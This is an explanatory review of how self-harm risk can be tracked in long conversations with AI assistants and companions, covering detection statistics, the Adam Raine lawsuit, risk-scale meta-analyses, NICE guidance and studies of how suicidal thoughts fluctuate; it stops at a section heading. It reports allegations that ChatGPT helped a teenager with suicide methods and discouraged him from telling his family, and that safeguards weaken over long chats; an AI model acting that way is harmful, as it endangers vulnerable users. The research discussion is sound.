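# Tracking changes in self-harm risk during long conversations with AI assistants and companions

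## What has to be tracked, and why long conversations make it hard

Tracking self-harm risk in conversations with AI systems means repeatedly estimating whether the person writing has moved closer to hurting or killing themselves, and adjusting the system's replies to fit. Large numbers of people have recently begun writing to chatbots about suicidal thoughts, and some do so in fragments over weeks, between questions about other things.

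Self-harm is deliberate injury or poisoning of oneself, with or without a wish to die. Suicidal ideation means thoughts of ending one's life, which clinicians grade by severity. The lowest grade, passive ideation, is a wish to be dead or not to wake up, with no thought of acting on it. Next come active thoughts of killing oneself, then thoughts that include a method, then some intention of acting, and finally a plan with the intent to carry it out. People move up and down this scale, so a system that records only whether someone has ever mentioned suicide misses most of the information needed to track their risk.

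An assistant is a general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that people use for tasks such as homework or cover letters. A companion, such as Replika, is a chatbot designed to keep up a personal relationship with the user. Users tend to disclose thoughts of self-harm to an assistant in the middle of another task, whereas companion users discuss their feelings every day, so a companion has to detect a change against that background. The two categories overlap, because people also get attached to assistants. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it.

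### How many people, and how well a detector can find them

The same post, from October 2025, contains the most widely quoted figure on suicide and chatbots, also 0.15%. This is the share of users active in a given week whose conversations include "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, and the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* puts the resulting number at 1.2 million people a week. By February 2026 the user base had passed 900 million, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the share held steady, the number would be about 1.35 million, but the February post doesn't give an updated share.

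OpenAI's estimate covers explicit signs of planning or intent, so it may not include users who only hint or who have passive ideation. A separate figure, 0.05% of messages, also includes implicit signs and ideation. The estimate counts "indicators of potential" planning, which are weaker evidence than planning itself. In *VERA-MH*, a test of how chatbots respond to suicidal users, Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) cite the estimate as 1.2 million people who express suicidal intent or a plan, which is a firmer claim than OpenAI made.

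Although 0.15% represents a very large number of people, cases this rare are hard to detect reliably, and four measures show why. The table gives invented results for a detector run over 1,000 conversations, ten of them with a person who is truly at risk.

| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 99 | 108 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 891 | 892 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

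The base rate is the share of conversations in which the condition is present, here 10 in 1,000, or 1%. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the detector flags, here 9 of 10, or 90%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag, here 891 of 990, also 90%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged conversations that are true cases, which is much lower here, at 9 of 108, or about 8%.

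Even with a better detector, most flags would be false alarms. Suppose sensitivity and specificity both rise to 99%, and the base rate is OpenAI's 0.15%. Among 100,000 users, the detector finds all but one or two of the 150 true cases, but it also flags about 1,000 of the 99,850 people who are not at risk. PPV is then about 13%, so roughly seven in eight flags are false alarms. OpenAI describes the same tradeoff between recall (sensitivity) and precision (PPV) in a footnote, saying that it has to tolerate false positives to catch a useful share of the dangerous conversations.

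The same arithmetic applies to the prevalence estimate. A tool that wrongly flagged one unaffected user in a thousand would report a rate of 0.1% in a population with no true cases, which is two thirds of the published figure. The post gives no error rates for its tool, but it warns that small differences in measurement can change the numbers substantially and that the estimates may change materially, so the figure is best read as an order of magnitude.

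The table is also uncertain because someone has to decide who belongs in the "at risk" column. With text alone, this is usually a clinician reading a transcript, and clinicians differ. When OpenAI had experts judge whether a model's replies in sensitive conversations were acceptable, they agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. They were judging the replies, but there is no obvious reason to expect that judging the person's state from the same text would be easier.

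### One message, one conversation, several conversations

Sometimes a single message gives a system enough information to respond, as when a person writes that they intend to kill themselves tonight. Tests of chatbots long focused on this situation because it is easy to set up. But Belli and colleagues point out that users may disclose suicidal thoughts in passing, or indirectly, after many turns. A test with one prompt and one reply cannot cover such disclosures.

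Suppose a woman asks an assistant to help her write instructions for looking after her cat, with the feeding times and the vet's number, for her sister to keep. People write such notes before a holiday. Now suppose that forty messages earlier, while working on a job application, she said that her family would manage better without her, and a little later that she had stopped making plans beyond the end of the month. The same request may now be part of putting her affairs in order, or it may still be about a holiday. The earlier remarks don't settle which it is, but they make the question worth asking.

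If those two remarks had come in a different chat three weeks earlier, a model that reads only today's conversation would have only the mentions of a cat, a vet and a sister, and nothing in them would be even ambiguous.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) treats the two versions as separate engineering problems. Within one conversation, the earlier text is available, and the company has to train the model to connect it with the later request. Across conversations, the system has to carry the earlier text forward, which OpenAI now does with short "safety summaries". The post also mentions the opposite failure, overreacting in ordinary conversations. That could easily happen in the cat example, since most people who write such notes are going on holiday.

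Some clinicians argue that the single message is the wrong thing to look at. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026), a viewpoint article from King's College London, argues that risk often accumulates over a long dialogue, with no single tipping point. On this view, a person can get worse while every message looks acceptable, because the harm comes through lost sleep, compulsive use and withdrawal from other people. The argument rests on reported cases and clinical impressions, and the article calls for studies linking donated transcripts to health records. Until researchers do these studies, nobody knows how common such slow deterioration is, or how often the chatbot contributes to it rather than merely accompanying it.

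### The case of Adam Raine

The best-documented case is that of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Orange County, California, who died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversation with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. The Tech Justice Law Project announced the suit for the plaintiffs' side in *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025). The following account of the conversations comes from the parents' later *First Amended Complaint*, by Edelson PC, and consists of allegations that no court has yet tested at trial.

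According to the parents, Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for geometry, chemistry and Spanish. In late autumn he wrote about loneliness, anxiety and feeling no happiness, and told ChatGPT that knowing he could end his life calmed him. From January 2025, they allege, the conversations turned to methods, and by spring he was describing attempts. They say ChatGPT gave him information that helped him and discouraged him from letting his family see what was happening.

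The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's moderation software, which scores each message for harmful content, flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm over that time. Of these, 181 scored above 50% confidence and 23 above 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. The last image he uploaded, on the day he died, allegedly scored 0% for self-harm risk.

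Those numbers are a strong reason to track how flags change over time. An alarm set at 90% confidence would have responded to 23 messages scattered over months and missed the final image, while the weekly count of flagged messages climbed steadily. But that count is harder to interpret because Adam's use of ChatGPT was also climbing, from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. This complication gets little attention in the complaint. Flagged messages and total use both rose roughly tenfold, so the share of his messages that were flagged may hardly have changed, and was perhaps one in a hundred at the end. A system that tracked the share could have missed a crisis that the weekly count would have revealed.

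Hindsight affects this evidence too, because the family's lawyers counted the flags of a boy they knew had died. The complaint does not give the number of other users who show a similar rise in flags and live, and the PPV cannot be calculated without it. The lawyers also cite OpenAI documentation that puts the moderation software's accuracy on self-harm content at up to 99.8%. But high accuracy can be misleading when such content is rare. If 0.05% of messages contain it, software that never flagged anything would be right 99.95% of the time.

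In a court filing of 25 November 2025, OpenAI called Adam's death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it of recurring suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it. The parents' complaint largely agrees on his history, quoting him as saying he had been suicidal since he was about 11. In a statement carried by PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*, OpenAI also objected that the original complaint quoted selectively from the chats. It gave the court the full transcripts under seal, so outsiders cannot check either side's reading.

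There could have been both a hundred referrals and a tenfold rise in flags. If so, the referrals were responses to individual messages and did not change as the situation did. Belli and colleagues warn more generally that a reply that is safe in isolation can, when repeated, leave a conversation unsafe as a whole.

The suit is now one of several against OpenAI that California has coordinated, according to an order of 3 February 2026 in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). By 1 December 2026, the group had grown to 33 lawsuits before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product, which would bring in the stricter rules of product liability, or a service, as OpenAI contends. KQED's *Families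 Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, published the same day, describes families still waiting to learn whether the law can hold the company responsible.

### When the safeguards themselves weaken

OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) on 26 August 2025, the day the Raines sued the company. In it, OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short, common exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows longer. For example, the model may correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent but, many messages later, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. The company also acknowledged that its classifiers sometimes underestimate the severity of content and fail to block it when they should.

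This problem differs from the one in the cat example, where the system misses the risk because the evidence is scattered. Here the system may notice the risk at message ten and still behave badly at message four hundred. Long conversations cause both problems together, and better detection alone fixes only the failure to notice.

OpenAI later published results from October 2025 tests of its models on long conversations chosen because they were likely to go wrong. According to Morrin, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies as the number of earlier messages rose, while the October version was much steadier. OpenAI reported that the newer models were over 95% reliable in longer conversations. Developers can therefore reduce this weakening, and models released since then need their own tests. The October test conversations ran to 40 turns, though, while Adam Raine, by his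 parents' account, was sending hundreds of messages a day.

### What a counsellor has that a chatbot lacks

A counsellor meeting someone in person can see a bandaged arm or a face that has stopped reacting, and a counsellor on the telephone can hear slurred speech and silences. A chatbot has mostly typed words to go on. Voice modes and uploaded photographs supply some of the missing information, but not all of it. Morrin doubts that anyone can reliably read a mental state from a transcript, since two people can write much the same thing in very different conditions. The article adds that, in psychiatric practice, the patients at highest risk are sometimes the ones who say least, which should worry anyone building a detector.

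The chatbot may also lack accurate information about who is writing and from where. A user can give a false age, share an account, or present their own situation as a friend's or as a short story. Even a correct name does not include a street address, which an ambulance crew would need first.

In Fortune (2025), Mehrotra, a physician and professor at Brown University's school of public health, says that when he thinks a patient is at high risk of suicide, he has a responsibility to intervene, if necessary by putting a hold on the person's civil liberties. He notes that chatbots have no such responsibility. A crisis worker can also hand a case to a colleague at the end of a shift and ask a supervisor about a call that felt wrong. With a chatbot, the user may be the only person who knows the conversation is taking place, unless the company has arranged for someone else to know.

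A chatbot is available at three in the morning, when the clinic is shut, and over a few months it can collect more of a person's own words than most therapists ever hear. That is the best argument for having it track changes in risk. But after a therapy session the patient goes back to people who might notice something, while chatbot conversations can continue for hours. The law firm Edelson PC alleges that by March 2025 Adam Raine was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day with ChatGPT, in sessions that often ran past two in the morning.

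## Decide what a risk score can be used for

The usefulness of a suicide risk score depends on the action it is used to justify as well as on its accuracy. A system could reduce months of a person's messages to a single number, the chance that this person will die by suicide, and use it to decide how to respond. Psychiatrists have tried much the same thing for over half a century, first with questionnaires and checklists and more recently with algorithms that learn from hospital records. The results are poor enough that England's guideline body tells clinicians not to base anyone's care on such scores. Yet a score far too weak to justify sending an ambulance may still be reason enough to ask someone how they are.

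### Fifty years of scales

A risk scale gives points for answers or facts, such as hopelessness or an earlier attempt, and a cut-off separates "high risk" patients from the rest. To test a scale, researchers score a group of patients, follow them for months or years, and count how many harm themselves or die. *Predicting suicidal behaviours using clinical instruments* (Carter, Milner and colleagues, 2018) pooled 70 such studies, mostly of people who had recently harmed themselves or were in psychiatric care. Of the patients the scales marked as high risk, 5.5% died by suicide.

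The PPV for later self-harm was 26.3%, but only 16.1% in the evaluations least prone to bias. About 16% of people who go to hospital after self-harm harm themselves again within a year, so on those numbers a clinician who followed the scale would have done about as well by picking patients at random. The comparison is rough, since the base rate comes from a different set of studies, but it shows why a PPV means little without the base rate.

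In *Instruments for the assessment of suicide risk*, Runeson, Odeberg and colleagues (2017) set a fairly low standard: a scale had to flag more than 80% of the people who later attempted or died by suicide, and fewer than 50% of the others. After excluding 14 of 35 studies for a high risk of bias, they found that none of the 15 scales in the remaining studies met it. SAD PERSONS, a checklist for psychiatric emergencies, flagged only 15% of the patients who went on to attempt suicide, though it flagged just 3% of the others. The Manchester Self-Harm Rule flagged 97% of the patients who made another attempt, but also 80% of those who didn't, so a hospital that acted on it would treat nearly everyone as high risk.

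Still, patients in the high-risk group do die by suicide more often. *Meta-Analysis of Longitudinal Cohort Studies of Suicide Risk Assessment among Psychiatric Patients* (Large, Kaneson and colleagues, 2016) pooled 37 studies with an average follow-up of just over five years. In these studies, 5.5% of the high-risk patients and 0.9% of the rest died by suicide. So the categories carry some information, but most high-risk patients did not die by suicide, and 44% of the suicides were in the lower-risk group. The extra care that a high-risk label brings may have saved some patients, which would make the scales look worse than they are. These studies cannot show how many were saved this way. Large and colleagues had expected newer studies to predict better than older ones, but found no sign of it.

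In the pooled figures from Large and colleagues, slightly more than half of the suicides were in the high-risk group. Reviews often claim instead that most suicides occur among low-risk patients. *Risk Assessment Tools and Data-Driven Approaches for Predicting and Preventing Suicidal Behavior*, for example, attributes this to the much larger number of low-risk patients. The claim fits the newer algorithms better, which use stricter cut-offs.

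Single risk factors are also weak predictors. In 2017, Franklin and colleagues reviewed 50 years of research, and *Development and validation of the Durham Risk Score* gives their main results for suicide attempts. The average risk factor raised the odds of a later attempt only 1.5 times, and no category of risk factor had an area under the curve (AUC) above 0.61. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person who later makes an attempt will score higher than a randomly chosen person who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

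For a chatbot, the most relevant risk factor is suicidal ideation, since that is what users disclose. *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) evaluated it as a test for later suicide, using 71 studies and nearly 4.7 million people. Its sensitivity was 41% and its specificity 86%. Of the people who expressed suicidal thoughts, 1.7% died by suicide over an average follow-up of nine years. Outside psychiatric settings, probably the closer match to chatbot users, this proportion (the PPV) was 0.3%. Sensitivity there was 22%, so nearly four in five of the people who later died by suicide had expressed no suicidal thoughts when assessed.

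In the meta-analysis, suicide plans were associated with about 8.5 times the odds of later suicide, compared with 3.2 times for unspecified ideation, although only four studies looked at plans. Researchers usually recorded ideation once, at the start of a follow-up that could last for years, but suicidal thoughts can come and go much faster than that. The meta-analysis therefore can't show what a message implies about someone's risk the next day.

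Among widely used scales, the screening version of the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS), which covers past behaviour as well as the severity of ideation, has the best result. In *Tools to Detect Risk of Death by Suicide*, Riblet, Matsunaga and colleagues (2023) reviewed 30 studies of 31 instruments. They compared the instruments by likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common a positive result is among people who die by suicide than among people who don't. Most instruments had a ratio of 2 or less, which Riblet and colleagues consider useless. Among patients leaving an emergency department, the Columbia screener had a ratio of 10.3 for suicide within three months.

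That is impressive for this field, but the same study also gives a likelihood ratio of 0.7 for a negative result. Together, the two ratios imply a sensitivity of about a third, meaning that roughly two thirds of the people who died had screened negative. The full scale also performed less well in studies of suicide attempts. *Development and validation of the Durham Risk Score* cites two in which the full scale's AUC was no more than 0.67.

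### Why a better test helps less than expected

Bayes' rule gives the PPV of any test from its sensitivity, its specificity and the base rate:

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) puts the base rate of suicide at 0.5% among patients in the year after they leave a psychiatric hospital. Among 100,000 such patients, 500 will die by suicide. A test with a sensitivity and a specificity of 80%, which is better than most of the scales above, would flag 400 of them. It would also flag 20% of the 99,500 who will not die by suicide, which is 19,900 people. The PPV would be 400 out of 20,300, or about 2%.

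The calculation is easier to follow in odds. Before the test, the odds that a given patient will die by suicide within the year are 1 to 199. The likelihood ratio is sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity), here 80% ÷ 20%, or 4. A flag multiplies the odds by 4, making them 4 to 199. The flag is informative because it roughly quadruples the patient's estimated risk, but that risk is still only about 2%.

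The next table applies the same formula to better tests and other base rates, using yearly base rates from Spittal and colleagues.

| Sensitivity and specificity | Suicide, general population (0.01%) | Suicide after psychiatric discharge (0.5%) | Repeat self-harm after hospital treatment (16%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% each | 0.04% | 2.0% | 43% |
| 90% each | 0.09% | 4.3% | 63% |
| 99% each | 1.0% | 33% | 95% |

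Cutting the test's error rate from 20% to 10% raises the PPV in the middle column from 2.0% to 4.3%, so about 96% of the flags are still false. Even if a test were right 99% of the time, which no test has come near, two thirds of the discharged patients it flagged would be false positives. The psychiatrist Pokorny worked out that example in 1983, and Carter and colleagues repeat it to show that even a very good test would be a poor basis for forcing people into hospital.

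People who will survive far outnumber those who will die, so most flags are false alarms, and catching more of the deaths barely raises the PPV. If the 80% test caught all 500 deaths while its specificity stayed the same, it would still flag 19,900 survivors, and the PPV would rise only from 2.0% to 2.5%. Higher specificity would raise the PPV much more, but the usual way to get it is to raise the cut-off, which makes the test miss more of the people who die.

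The problem is worse over shorter periods. A crisis worker wants to know about the next few days, and far fewer people die in a few days than in a year. Spittal and colleagues give the example of self-harm after psychiatric discharge, which has a base rate of 6.5% over a year and 2.1% over the first four weeks. With a likelihood ratio of 20, twice what current algorithms achieve, the PPV would be 58% for the year but only 30% for the four weeks.

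Low scores are misleading in a different way, because they seem more reassuring than they are. In the worked example, 99.9% of the unflagged patients survive the year, compared with 99.5% of all patients, and 100 of the 500 deaths are among people with low scores. A system that used fewer precautions whenever the score was low would use fewer with those 100 people too.

### Whether machine learning changes this

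In *Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models* (2021), Corke and colleagues examined whether algorithms with thousands of variables predict suicide better than scales, which use a handful of questions. Belsher and colleagues had already reviewed 17 statistical models and concluded, as Corke and colleagues quote them, that the models classified people well overall but that their accuracy in predicting a future suicide was "near zero". Both can be true because high overall accuracy is easy to reach when the outcome is rare.

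Spittal and colleagues have since pooled 53 studies of machine learning, covering 35 million records and 249,000 cases of suicide or hospital-treated self-harm. In studies that followed a whole group of patients over time, the algorithms flagged 45% of the people who later died by suicide, with a specificity of 95%. Of all the people flagged, 6% died by suicide (the PPV). Spittal and colleagues conclude that the algorithms are no better than traditional scales and too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment.

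Individual studies often report far better figures, usually because of their design. Case-control studies compare people who harmed themselves with people who did not, often in equal numbers, which creates an artificial base rate of 50%. In one study from the review, Fernandes and colleagues (2018) used a sample of British psychiatric records in which 78% were cases. Their method wrongly flagged 70% of the non-cases and still had a PPV of 83%. The case-control design also inflates sensitivity. For self-harm, the algorithms caught 82% of cases in case-control studies but only 46% in studies that followed a whole group. A vendor's claim of 80% or 90% accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what share of the test cases were positive.

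"No better than traditional scales" slightly understates these algorithms' performance on one measure, the likelihood ratio. A flag from them has a likelihood ratio of about 10 for suicide, while the ratio works out at less than 3 for the high-risk categories that Large and colleagues studied. Part of the gap is probably due to the strict cut-offs common in this research, which often flag only the top 5% of patients. The AUC, which doesn't depend on the cut-off, was 0.69 for suicide, close to the 0.68 that McHugh and colleagues got using only whether the person had expressed suicidal thoughts.

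The quality of the research is also low, with only three of the 53 studies at low risk of bias. Nearly all 53 used health records, insurance claims or national registries. A language model reading someone's own words has different information, some only minutes old, and might predict better than a model that uses records of last year's prescriptions. Showing that would require linking conversations to later deaths and injuries. Even if the language model did predict better, the base rate would still limit its positive predictive value.

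### What NICE tells clinicians to do instead

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) writes clinical guidelines for England. In its 2022 guideline on self-harm, NICE tells staff not to use risk scales to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment or who goes home. It also tells them not to sort people into low, medium and high risk for these purposes, with or without a scale.

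NICE recommends a psychosocial assessment instead of a score. A mental health professional should carry it out as early as possible after an episode of self-harm, talking with the person about why they did it, what they need, their history, current circumstances that could change, upcoming events, and what protects them. The assessment includes a "risk formulation", an explanation of what drives this person's risk. A nurse can do much more with the knowledge that a patient has a custody hearing on Thursday and has stopped sleeping than with a score of seven out of ten.

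NICE tells family doctors to prioritise referral to mental health professionals when a person's distress is "rising, high or sustained", or when suicidal intent or the frequency of self-harm is increasing. A doctor can judge this by comparing how someone is now with how they were before, without estimating their chance of dying. A chatbot that tracks risk could reasonably copy this part of the guideline, although NICE wrote it for people who have already harmed themselves and are seeing a professional.

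Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2026), in *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*, argue that NICE went further than its evidence. Its review of risk tools included only two studies. Both compared the judgments of different kinds of clinician, and neither tested whether using a tool changed patients' outcomes. The committee relied mainly on its own experience and decided that no further research was needed. NHS England has since extended the advice to all mental health practitioners without a new review. Seyedsalehi and Fazel point to 2024 guidance in which the US Departments of Veterans Affairs and Defense treat screening as an important part of care and say the effects of prediction models still need study.

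Both camps have a stake in the outcome. Fazel helped develop a family of prediction tools, while Carter chaired the Australian guideline that also advises against them, and his co-author Kapur chaired an earlier NICE guideline. The criticism of NICE's procedure looks fair. But Seyedsalehi and Fazel wanted NICE to consider evidence on how accurately the tools predict, and that is largely the kind of evidence that Carter, Runeson and Spittal each pooled with their colleagues. It supports the ban on using scores to decide who gets care. It doesn't support NICE's further claim that the tools' harms outweigh their benefits, because hardly anyone has measured either. Seyedsalehi and Fazel also oppose using the tools before researchers have validated them and tested their effects.

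### When a low PPV is good enough

The best defence of prediction models is that a flag with a low PPV can still be useful, depending on what it is used for. Carter and colleagues make this point, though they are otherwise critical of the scales. Committing someone to hospital against their will would require a very high PPV, because it is intrusive and expensive, its benefit is unclear, and it can damage a person's job and social standing. A lower PPV could be enough for a short course of effective therapy that is unlikely to hurt the people who didn't need it.

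Even a weak score can usefully identify a group at higher risk. In American mental health clinics, Simon and colleagues (2018) built a model whose top 5% of risk scores accounted for 48% of the suicides over the following 90 days. Its PPV for suicide was 0.3%, according to a table compiled by Spittal and colleagues. A manager with money for a few thousand follow-up calls would do much better to call people in that 5% than patients chosen at random, even though almost none of the people who answered would have died by suicide. Kessler and colleagues (2020) took a similar approach with American veterans leaving psychiatric hospitals, and their model had a PPV of 1.2%, compared with a base rate of 0.3%.

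Ross and colleagues (2021) simulated American primary care to estimate how accurate such a model must be to be worth paying for. According to Spittal and colleagues, at a specificity of 95%, a programme of active contact and follow-up could be cost-effective if the model caught 17% of cases, and cognitive behavioural therapy if it caught 36%. Many existing algorithms meet these requirements, which correspond to PPVs of about 1.7% and 3.5% at the 0.5% base rate used earlier.

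Spittal and colleagues reply that a test with a sensitivity below 50% misses more cases than it finds, and that many of the people it misses would have benefited from help. This objection is serious when places are scarce and people with low scores go without help. It matters much less when the action is a question in a chat window, because asking one more person costs the company almost nothing and takes nothing away from anyone else. The objection is serious again when staff have to read the flagged conversations, because if a company has only ten readers, the people at the bottom of the queue have to wait.

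A developer can defend using a risk score to add something, such as a direct question, a closer reading of earlier messages, or an earlier place in a reviewer's queue. It is much harder to defend using a score to take something away, for instance by dropping the question because the score is low, or by giving a person who says they are suicidal a lighter response because other people have scored higher. A positive predictive value of 2% can't justify sending police to someone's home, since 98 of every 100 visits would go to people who were not going to die by suicide in the period the score covers. This argument assumes that asking a question does little harm, which needs checking, particularly for users who are asked every day.

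Nobody yet knows whether offering extra help based on a risk score saves lives. Seyedsalehi and Fazel list an ongoing randomised trial of a prediction model in American mental health clinics, and another that tested whether computer prompts could lead clinicians to assess patients in person. The cost-effectiveness results come from simulations and hold only if follow-up care works as well in practice as it did in the studies behind them.

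### Recognising what someone is saying now

Nearly all of this evidence concerns prediction, but a chatbot's first task is to recognise whether a user is talking about suicide now and, if that is unclear, to find out. When the woman from the earlier example asks for help with instructions for looking after her cat, the system doesn't need to work out whether she will be alive in a year. The conversation may contain direct evidence of her present state, while a prediction also depends on things that haven't happened yet, such as a quarrel, a relapse or a call from a friend.

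Recognizing signs of suicide risk is easier than forecasting suicide, partly because the signs are much more common than the deaths. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users show explicit signs of possible planning or intent in a given week, whereas about 0.01% of the general population dies by suicide each year, or 0.0002% each week. ChatGPT users are not the general population, but even if nine tenths of OpenAI's figure were false positives, the signs would still be dozens of times more common than the deaths. With a sensitivity and specificity of 99%, the PPV for the signs was about 13%, but a forecast of suicide within the week with the same accuracy would have a PPV of only about 0.02%, or one correct flag in 5,000.

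Mistakes in recognizing that someone is suicidal are also easier to correct than mistakes in prediction. If a system flags someone as possibly suicidal, it can ask them, and the answer may settle the question within a minute. A prediction can't be checked this way, because if the system acts on it and the person lives, nobody can tell whether the action saved them or the alarm was false.

There is some evidence that people's own accounts are more useful than scores, even for prediction. *Accuracy of individual and combined risk-scale items* describes an English study of patients whom hospitals had referred to psychiatric teams after self-harm. The patients' evaluations and those of their clinicians predicted repeat self-harm better than the risk scales did.

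Even an accurate system can't recognise suicidal thoughts that a person hides or hasn't had yet. The low sensitivity that McHugh and colleagues found suggests that many people who later die by suicide are hiding such thoughts, or haven't yet had them, when they are assessed. McHugh and colleagues still conclude that clinicians should always ask about suicidal thoughts, because the answer shows how distressed a person is, regardless of how well it predicts suicide. They leave open whether ideation would be a better predictor if researchers measured it in real time, closer to the event. A companion that talks to someone every evening could follow suicidal thoughts this way, provided it attends to the signals that change with them.

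## Choose signals that follow how suicidal thoughts change

Suicidal thoughts can intensify and fade within hours, so a tracker needs signals that can change as quickly. Many established risk factors can't, such as a past suicide attempt. An attempt five years ago raises a person's risk, but that history is the same every day, so a chatbot can't use it to decide whether to respond differently tonight.

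### How quickly the thoughts rise and fall

Researchers used to ask about suicidal thoughts at long intervals, typically two years apart, but smartphones let them ask several times a day. Kleiman, Turner and colleagues (2017) did this in *Examination of Real-Time Fluctuations in Suicidal Ideation and Its Risk Factors*. They studied 54 adults who had attempted suicide in the past year, prompting them four times a day for 28 days, and 36 psychiatric inpatients during their hospital stays. At each prompt, people rated their desire to kill themselves, their intention to do so and their ability to resist the urge.

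In both groups, more than a quarter of the ratings differed from the previous one, usually given four to eight hours earlier, by at least one standard deviation (how far a person's ratings typically stray from their own average). Nearly everyone had at least one swing that large. Someone who answered every prompt would have one about once a day, and about half would be improvements, so a swing alone is a poor warning sign. But the ratings weren't just noise. Among the 54 adults, about 40% of a rise above a person's usual level remained at the next prompt.

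*Mapping the timescale of suicidal thinking* (Coppersmith, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 105 adults with recent suicidal thoughts even more often, five times a day for six weeks. On some days, participants also received hour-long bursts of surveys ten minutes apart. They rated their desire to kill themselves separately from their intent to do so. Periods of elevated suicidal thinking lasted one to three hours on average. A rating of intent helped predict later intent for only two to three hours, whereas desire predicted later desire for about 20 hours.

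A rise in desire also tended to come before a rise in intent, and the link was strongest at a lag of two to three hours. This is probably the study's most useful result for a chatbot, because someone who writes that they want to die may not yet intend to act on it, and there may be time to talk before that changes.

Even in this group, 56% of participants most often rated their desire as "not at all", and 74% most often gave that rating for intent. A calm conversation is therefore weak evidence that someone has stopped having suicidal thoughts.

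How long an episode appears to last depends on how often researchers ask. Coppersmith and colleagues estimated that severe desire lasted 9.5 hours based on the widely spaced surveys alone, but 1.4 hours based on the closely spaced ones. Part of that gap may come from people answering the same question a little differently ten minutes later, which can look like a real change in a statistical model. But the widely spaced surveys also missed six of the 31 people who ever reported high intent, because those six reported it only in the ten-minute surveys.

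The participants were adults recruited online. They answered 39% of the surveys on average, and may have skipped those that arrived at their worst moments. The study also didn't record suicide attempts, so it can't show which of the many short peaks are dangerous.

### From the decision to the act

Some people appear to move from a first thought to an attempt faster than even these surveys could follow. In an Austrian study, Deisenhammer and colleagues interviewed 82 patients within three days of a suicide attempt, and 48% said that ten minutes or less had passed between the first thought of that attempt and the act (cited in Bagge, Littlefield and colleagues, 2022, *A controlled examination of acute warning signs for suicide attempts*).

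In *Rapid intensification of suicide risk preceding suicidal behavior among primary care patients*, Bryan, Allen and colleagues (2023) enrolled 2,744 patients at American military clinics and asked them about suicidal thoughts and acts over the following year. About a third dropped out. Of the rest, 52 reported suicidal behaviour, which included attempts that they or someone else stopped at the last minute. Only 20 described the textbook sequence of thoughts, then a plan, then the act. For 30 of the 52 (58%), the thoughts or plans of that period began on the same day as the behaviour or later.

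Bryan and colleagues doubt that risk rose quickly in these 30 people because they had returned to a plan they made and put aside years earlier. Most of the 30 had been suicidal before, but so had most of the people whose risk rose gradually, and seven of the 30 said they had never had a suicidal thought until then.

All of these figures depend on memory. The Austrian patients were recalling minutes of extreme distress, and they were asked only about the first thought of the current episode, so they may have had suicidal thoughts for years before it. The American patients were interviewed by telephone and had to date events from up to six months earlier. Nine of them dated the thoughts after the act, which is possible but could also be a mistake. People who died could not be interviewed. The ten-minute figure is best taken as evidence that the last step is often very short, rather than as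 a measurement of how long a crisis takes to develop.

Even so, a tracker will have no warning in some cases. In others, the warning will be old and weak, such as the positive screen for suicide risk that 11 of the 30 fast-moving patients had when they joined the study.

### A lasting baseline and short episodes

Fluid vulnerability theory, which the psychologist David Rudd proposed in 2006, fits much of this evidence. *First- and Second-Generation Psychological Theories of Suicidal Behaviour*, a review that calls it "Variable Predisposition Theory", describes two kinds of risk that act together. Baseline risk is stable, differs from person to person and is hard to change. Acute risk is a temporary "suicidal mode" in which thoughts, feelings, bodily arousal and behaviour all shift together. According to *Web-Based Eye Movement Desensitization and Reprocessing for Adults With Suicidal Ideation*,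 a trial protocol that draws on the theory, an outside event or something internal, such as a memory, can trigger this mode. The review adds that each episode may make the next one easier to trigger.

On this account, the same quarrel could give one person a bad night and push another, whose baseline risk is higher, into a crisis. That person's baseline risk would still be higher after the crisis passed.

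In the study by Coppersmith and colleagues, some participants' ratings fit the theory closely, with long runs of zeros broken by episodes that typically lasted an hour or two. That duration excludes episodes that ran overnight, which were probably among the longest. Other participants' ratings fluctuated constantly, with no distinct episodes. One of the study's statistical models is also based on the assumption that people return to a stable level, so its finding that they do does not independently support the theory.

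Bryan and colleagues offer a model that allows for both gradual and sudden change. In their model, some people move through every stage, while others jump from low risk to high because the states in between are too unstable to last. If that's right, a tracker that requires signs of each stage of ideation in turn will miss the people who jump.

### Warning signs and how well they hold up

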